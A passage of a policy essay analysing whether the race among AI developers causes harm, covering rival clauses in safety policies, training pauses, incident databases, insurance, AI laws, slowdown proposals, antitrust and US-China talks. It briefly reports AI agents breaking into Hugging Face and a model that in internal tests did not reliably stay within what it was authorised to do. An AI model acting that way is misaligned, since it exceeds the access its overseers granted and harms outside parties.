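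Even a verdict for the families might not settle whether the race was to blame. A jury could find that ChatGPT was dangerous and that OpenAI should have known it without deciding why Altman chose 13 May. The internal messages that lawyers obtain during the case may be better evidence of the race's role than the verdict.

### Safety policies that make room for rivals

Developers sometimes state a competitive motive themselves. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

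That last promise limits how far such a clause can lower standards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams repeatedly undercut each other's precautions. Suppose instead that Alder and Birch both follow OpenAI's rule, with safeguards worth 80 and 70 on some scale, and a third company releases a dangerous system with safeguards worth 40. Alder and Birch may both drop to 41, but neither may be the first to lower its safeguards or go below 40, so the least careful developer in effect sets the minimum for the others.

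Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike the OpenAI clause, which depends on what a rival has released, this condition depends on how close a rival is. It resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model that a leading team can be fully safe and stay ahead only when its lead is large enough.

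In these policies, developers admit that rivals' conduct can affect how careful they will be. The policies also pass the comparison with a monopolist, since a company without rivals could never invoke either clause. Anthropic even changed a decision by giving up a commitment. But this does not establish any harm. A looser promise makes a future accident more likely only if the company would have kept the stricter one and the pause would have prevented something.

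Supporters of racing could defend such a clause, since a pause might hand the lead to a less careful company. But the developer that benefits from an exception also judges whether its conditions have been met.

### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training later in 2026, which counts against the strongest claim about the race, that no developer can risk stopping. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for models it was preparing to deploy. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

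In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced a broader pause on all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

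Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. That gave him a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves, but it isn't evidence that the concerns were invented.

These decisions caused delays, so they are evidence that rivalry doesn't always determine what companies do, but they are weaker evidence that it has little effect. Most of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so the companies may have stopped to protect their reputations or avoid regulation. A model that doesn't stay within its limits is also a worse product, so a company without rivals might have shelved it too. And because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work at around the same time, each may have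 fallen less far behind the other than if it had stopped alone.

The counterfactual test applies to cautious decisions as well as careless ones. To measure how much the race mattered, analysts would have to know how long OpenAI would have paused without competitors. If it would have paused for eight weeks instead of two, competition shortened the pause by six weeks, even though the public saw only a company putting safety first.

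### Why incident records seldom settle the matter

A handful of prominent cases can't show how often the race causes harm. Databases of AI incidents contain many more, but they rarely show why a developer acted as it did.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how harm occurs in the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,200 incidents. She developed her categories from over 200 incidents that CSET had already analysed, then checked them against a random sample of 200. There are six:

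- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose.
- **Misuse:** somebody uses a system to do harm against the developer's intentions.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** a cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully.
- **AI failures:** a system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people supervising a system don't correct it.
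- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where somebody has installed it.

CSET's framework has no category for competition because it follows a "chain of harm" that runs from deployment to injury. Alder's cancelled tests came before deployment, so they would fall outside the chain. The Uber crash fits the category of human oversight failures, where Hoffmann discusses drivers who stop watching partly automated cars. That classification is consistent with the NTSB's finding about the operator, but it doesn't explain why Uber had put only one person in the car.

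The death of Adam Raine is harder to classify. His family describes a defective product, which would make the death an AI failure, or harm by design if OpenAI had meant to hurt people. OpenAI calls it misuse, but Hoffmann's misuse category covers only malicious use. Choosing between these labels would not show whether competition with Google contributed to his death.

Hoffmann acknowledges that judging close cases would require information about developers' decisions that is generally unavailable. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, she assumes harm in such cases was unintentional. The database also depends on journalists, so it contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and probably too few undramatic ones. A company's private decision to shorten a test will seldom make the news unless somebody leaks it or sues.

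The AI risk repository compiled at MIT has a heading for competitive dynamics, but it doesn't solve the problem of tracing harms to the race. A typical news report wouldn't contain the evidence to justify filing an incident under that heading.

The records suggest that a good deal of harm has little to do with the race to build the most capable AI. Hoffmann finds that, so far, the risk of harm is only weakly related to how capable a model is, and many of her examples involve simple systems with a single purpose. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy affected more than 19% of the people in the programme. The state wasn't competing with anyone to provide the care, although the company that sold the software may have had competitors.

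One group of her examples does involve competition, but for sales. Online marketplaces such as Amazon India allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products over those of other sellers. Nothing in the allegation suggests that they were trying to develop AI first.

Better statistics could reveal an effect of the race without proving it in any single case. Suppose researchers found 40 similar product launches, of which 20 came within a month of a rival's announcement. If 8 of those 20 products later caused serious harm, compared with 4 of the other 20, the researchers might estimate that rivalry accounted for about 4 of the 8, without knowing which 4. But companies may launch close together because a new technique has just become available, and that technique might make the products dangerous. The researchers would also need to know how long each developer had planned to test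 its product and how long it actually did.

### How strong the link is in each case

| Case | Competitive motive | Decision it changed | Link to harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Reported by employees, mixed with fear of cancellation | Not established | Official findings link weakened safeguards to the crash | Plausible contribution, thin evidence |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Alleged, and consistent with the launch date | Alleged, with an admission that testing was squeezed | Disputed, and doubtful for the launch date alone | Unproven |
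| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Stated by the companies | Anthropic gave up a commitment; OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements | No injury identified | Strong evidence about promises, none about harm |
| Pauses, delays and the shelved release | May have shortened the pauses | Unknown | Companies held back to prevent harm | Evidence that rivalry can be resisted |

New documents could change the first two ratings considerably. If a 2017 message showed that an Uber manager proposed using one operator to catch up with Waymo, it would connect rivalry to the loss of a safeguard, which investigators have already examined. In the OpenAI litigation, a message from Altman about beating Google would establish the motive, but the link to Raine's death would still be doubtful. The original test plan would be the most useful document for establishing that link, if it included long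 conversations with suicidal users and OpenAI dropped those tests to meet the new date.

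## What each way of drawing the line means for law and policy

It is rarely possible to prove that competition caused a particular injury, but a government can often prevent similar injuries without that proof. If the law requires medical tests of every chatbot before it goes on sale, Alder has to run them whether its managers fear their competitor Birch or are short of money.

Most AI rules, such as testing requirements, incident reporting and liability, act on the last step before a harm or close to it. Other measures act on the race itself, by limiting how fast all competitors move or by making them less afraid of each other.

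### How a rule on products changes the race

A rule on the last step can also weaken the race if it binds every competitor. In the earlier example, waiting a month to run the tests cost Alder $10 million with Birch close behind and $2 million without a rival, while skipping them cost $4 million. If both companies skip the tests, neither gains customers and each expects to lose $4 million. If the law makes both run them, both launch late, customers have nowhere else to go, and each loses about $2 million. Each company is therefore better off under the rule, though neither would have run the tests alone.

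This helps explain why companies ask for regulation. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A company can sincerely want such a law and still race until it is passed.

The effect is weaker when the rule doesn't cover foreign competitors. Suppose a foreign company, Cedar, doesn't have to run the tests and can win half the customers that Alder would have lost to Birch. Waiting then costs Alder $2 million plus half of the other $8 million, or $6 million. That is more than the $4 million it expects to lose by skipping the tests, so Alder now has a reason to oppose the rule.

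A country can solve much of this problem by applying the rule to everything sold there, including Cedar's chatbot, but it can't do the same for training, because Cedar can train abroad. A rule about sales also leaves Alder and Birch free to race each other inside their laboratories.

### Liability and insurance

Liability changes a company's costs without requiring a particular test. Alder would run the tests if it had to pay the full $2 billion for an accident, but a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". If Alder is worth $300 million, its expected cost from skipping the tests is at most 2% of $300 million, or $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of waiting.

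Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer that had to cover the whole $2 billion would charge Alder about $40 million more if it skipped the tests, so Alder would run them. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether Alder ran them. If all companies pay the same premium, insurance makes them less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem known as moral hazard.

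*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. The paper predicts the largest benefit for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, since customers already punish bad products. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt an outsider, though it was far from catastrophic.

Insurers can race too, by charging too little to win business. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers, for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The company Trout works for underwrites AI risks but didn't fund the research.

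### What triggers each law

The EU AI Act mainly applies once a provider places a system on the market (first makes it available in the EU) or puts it into service, which can include using it in-house for its intended purpose. The Act excludes research, testing and development before then, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems that exist only for scientific research.

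The Act's duties start earlier for the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing power threshold, which may happen before training ends. It also has to assess serious risks from developing the model, as well as from selling or using it. But these duties fall on companies that put such models on the market, so a company that kept a model purely for its own research could argue that they didn't apply.

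California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, explicitly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send summaries of their assessments to a state agency. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law would therefore cover a dangerous system that Alder used only in its own laboratory, but not the harm to the man who spent a week in hospital.

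Illinois's SB 315 uses audits, which are limited to the duties being checked. If Alder's safety plan covers internal use, an auditor could find out in March, months before a release, whether staff were following it. If the plan covers only finished products, the auditor may have no reason to check internal use.

| Law | Harm before release | Harm after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly outside its scope, except real-world tests, some in-house use and the most powerful general-purpose models | Covered, with duties that depend on the kind of system |
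| California's SB 53 | Covered if the risk is catastrophic, including risk from internal use | Covered if the risk is catastrophic |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on whether the audited duties extend to internal work | Depends on the audited duties |

None of these triggers depends on whether a developer was racing. Each law therefore applies to a column of the earlier table of harms by cause and timing, and treats the race-driven harms in that column like the others. The exception is the attack on a rival's data centre, which rules for developers can't prevent.

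Rules triggered by a model's release matter less if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Ya Libnan's repost cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report from the news aggregator Freedom Bunker. A company in that position may sell no new models while using an unreleased one to help build the next.

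Laws could also produce better evidence about the race. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California requires frontier developers to report critical ones. If these reports included a model's planned and actual testing times, investigators could see whether a rival's launch had shortened the tests. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's reports are not public, so outside researchers still couldn't use them.

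### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July 2026, AI company employees wrote a letter titled "pacing the frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase in an essay on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

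The second part of Amodei's essay, on 30 November, turned to legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes five rules:

- Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models.
- Evaluators get the same kind of access as employees.
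- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The government can block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't kept up.

The first three would help outsiders see danger before release, whatever had caused it. The last two limit speed directly.

The waiting period would have the greatest effect if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose each new model halves the time needed to build its successor, from six months to three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. If the company did nothing useful during a 90-day wait, the six-month cycle would become 50% longer and the three-week cycle would become more than five times as long. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so the actual delay would be shorter.

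Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on itself and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. A company that takes the race seriously has a reason to set itself a shorter wait than it would accept if every company had to wait.

The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei promised a longer delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety or security by January, and he denied that an incident had prompted the postponement. If that is true, the postponement is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins.

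On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold.

Some politicians want to go further than the slowdown Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has called for. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause because he thinks safe AI is possible and, like those who argue for racing, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

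None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that it is still unclear how the party will act on AI and that the states may act sooner (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promise to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all three.

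The accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, so it covers harm before release more plainly than the EU AI Act does. But its four layers don't limit how fast companies develop AI. It makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That approach is better suited to companies that are careless independently of each other than to companies that are careless because they are competing.

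The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or testing method. A company in a hurry could therefore choose a lenient auditor. Amodei welcomed the accord but, according to InfoCom, warned that a single company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to put the public at risk.

### What the United States and China have agreed

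In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the two sides would use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

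The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

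These measures could make the race less dangerous without slowing it. Human involvement in military decisions responds to the fear of a "flash war" between automated weapons. A warning channel might keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Neither would stop a developer from shortening its tests. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

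### Checking that rivals have slowed down

Rivals that agree to slow down also need a way to check on each other. In the earlier payoff table, state A did better by racing if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to race. Suppose A is 90% sure that B is racing in secret, and inspectors then visit B and find nothing.

- If inspectors catch half of all secret projects, A is still 82% sure that B is racing (0.45 ÷ 0.55), so it races too.
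- If they catch 80% of them, A is only 64% sure (0.18 ÷ 0.28), so it holds back.

This assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Inspections have to be good enough to change a suspicious government's mind, but they don't have to be perfect.

A promise not to start a very large training run is easier to check than Amodei's waiting period, because such a run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide completely. The waiting period covers what a company's researchers do with a model that already exists, on computers that would be running anyway. An inspector would need the company's internal records to know whether the company had kept to it. This is one reason to give evaluators the same access as employees, although an evaluator with that much access could leak secrets to a rival.

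An American law could require companies to admit evaluators, but Chinese and American laboratories are much less likely to admit each other's evaluators. The new warning channel requires less of both governments because each reports its own incidents, but that also gives each less reason to trust the other's reports.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less or launch later. If two AI companies agree to share what they know about an attack on their chatbots, customers benefit. But if they agree not to launch before September, customers wait longer and may pay more, even if both companies use the time for testing. An outsider may find it hard to tell that agreement from one made by a cartel.

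AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the big companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

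Other current and former officials think an exemption is unnecessary because the law already allows real cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. It also describes how companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. But the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Mondaq also advises companies to keep making their decisions independently, which a pact to slow down would prevent.

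The legal risk is enough to discourage companies from coordinating to slow AI development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September lawsuit accusing the four companies of doing this and possibly harming paying subscribers. It appeared nine days after Amodei's first essay. The suit doesn't show that the companies made any such agreement.

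In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. A statute that imposed the same wait on everyone would largely avoid the question, because companies obeying the law wouldn't need an agreement. But it might still hurt newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 25% of the revenue of one with $20 million. Exempting small developers would reduce the burden, but safety advocates point out that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anybody can download and modify them.

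### Those who don't join

The usual objection to a slowdown is that it helps whoever doesn't join, which could happen within one country. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. It also reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Alder has a three-month lead and waits six weeks alone, it loses about half that lead.

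An American law can stop this among American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If every American company waited 90 days before releasing each new generation and Chinese developers didn't wait at all, the lead would shrink by up to nine months over three generations, enough to erase most or all of it. This is the worst case, because it assumes American companies make no progress while they wait.

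It also assumes that Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever American companies do. If they partly copy American models, slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Amodei seems to think copying matters, since he wants to crack down on "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

His main proposal is to combine domestic rules with barriers against China. The United States would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cut off remote access to data centres, and companies would guard their models more closely. American developers could then slow down and still stay ahead. Trump, by contrast, has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom.

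Restricting Chinese access to technology may ease the race for American companies, since a longer lead could give them time to be careful. But it may also intensify the race between the United States and China, and a dispute over chips could bring the two states closer to conflict. Washington tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

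### A risk that no single company can remove

The experts in the Delphi study considered the race one of the most severe AI risks. Saeri and colleagues, from the same research group, then checked whether large companies mention it. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT repository, and had people check the results.

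None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. For the largest 1,000, the estimate for competitive dynamics is 0.9%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4.9%. That estimate comes from one company, because each company in the random sample represents nine.

Most of these companies, such as food manufacturers, aren't racing to build AI and may have little to report. But the largest 100 also include 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and none of them acknowledged the race either.

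The study measured what companies acknowledge in public, so it can't show how they handle the race internally. It also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues chose their sample in December 2025. Both have safety policies that openly take rivals' actions into account. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so a repeat study might include it.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that harm others. They propose that every large company report on a common set of risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in AI. A developer could then have to report on risks from the race to build AI, while a food manufacturer wouldn't. They also want companies to state which precaution addresses which risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some precaution, but they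 rarely connected it to a particular risk.

Even so, Alder can't honestly promise to remove the race, but it can take responsibility for how it responds. Its board could require a written reason whenever managers shorten a test after a rival's announcement, and the independent committee in the White House Accord would be well suited to receive it. A regulator can take responsibility for the rules that bind both Alder and Birch, and a mutual insurer could watch for members that cut corners to overtake the others. Only governments acting together can take responsibility for the rivalry between states.

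### Treating the wrong cause

Suppose Alder and Birch each have a million customers, and their untested chatbots injure 10 people per million each year, or 20 in total. Proper testing would cut the rate to 2 per million.

If the race caused the missing tests but a regulator blames Alder's managers, the regulator might order only Alder to test. Testing would delay Alder's new versions, and 900,000 of its customers would move to Birch. Birch would then injure 19 people a year and Alder one every five years, so the order would prevent fewer than one injury a year. The regulator might even conclude that testing doesn't work.

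The regulator might also make the opposite mistake and blame the race when the companies skip tests because other people pay for most of their accidents. It might then let the companies agree on a slower schedule. They would launch later and face less competition, but they would still have no reason to spend money on tests, so 20 people a year would still be hurt.

Ordering both companies to test would cut the number to 4 under either diagnosis, so a regulator that can't tell which is right could start with that order if the harm comes from products it can inspect. The order would not reduce the danger that two governments will fight over who leads in AI.
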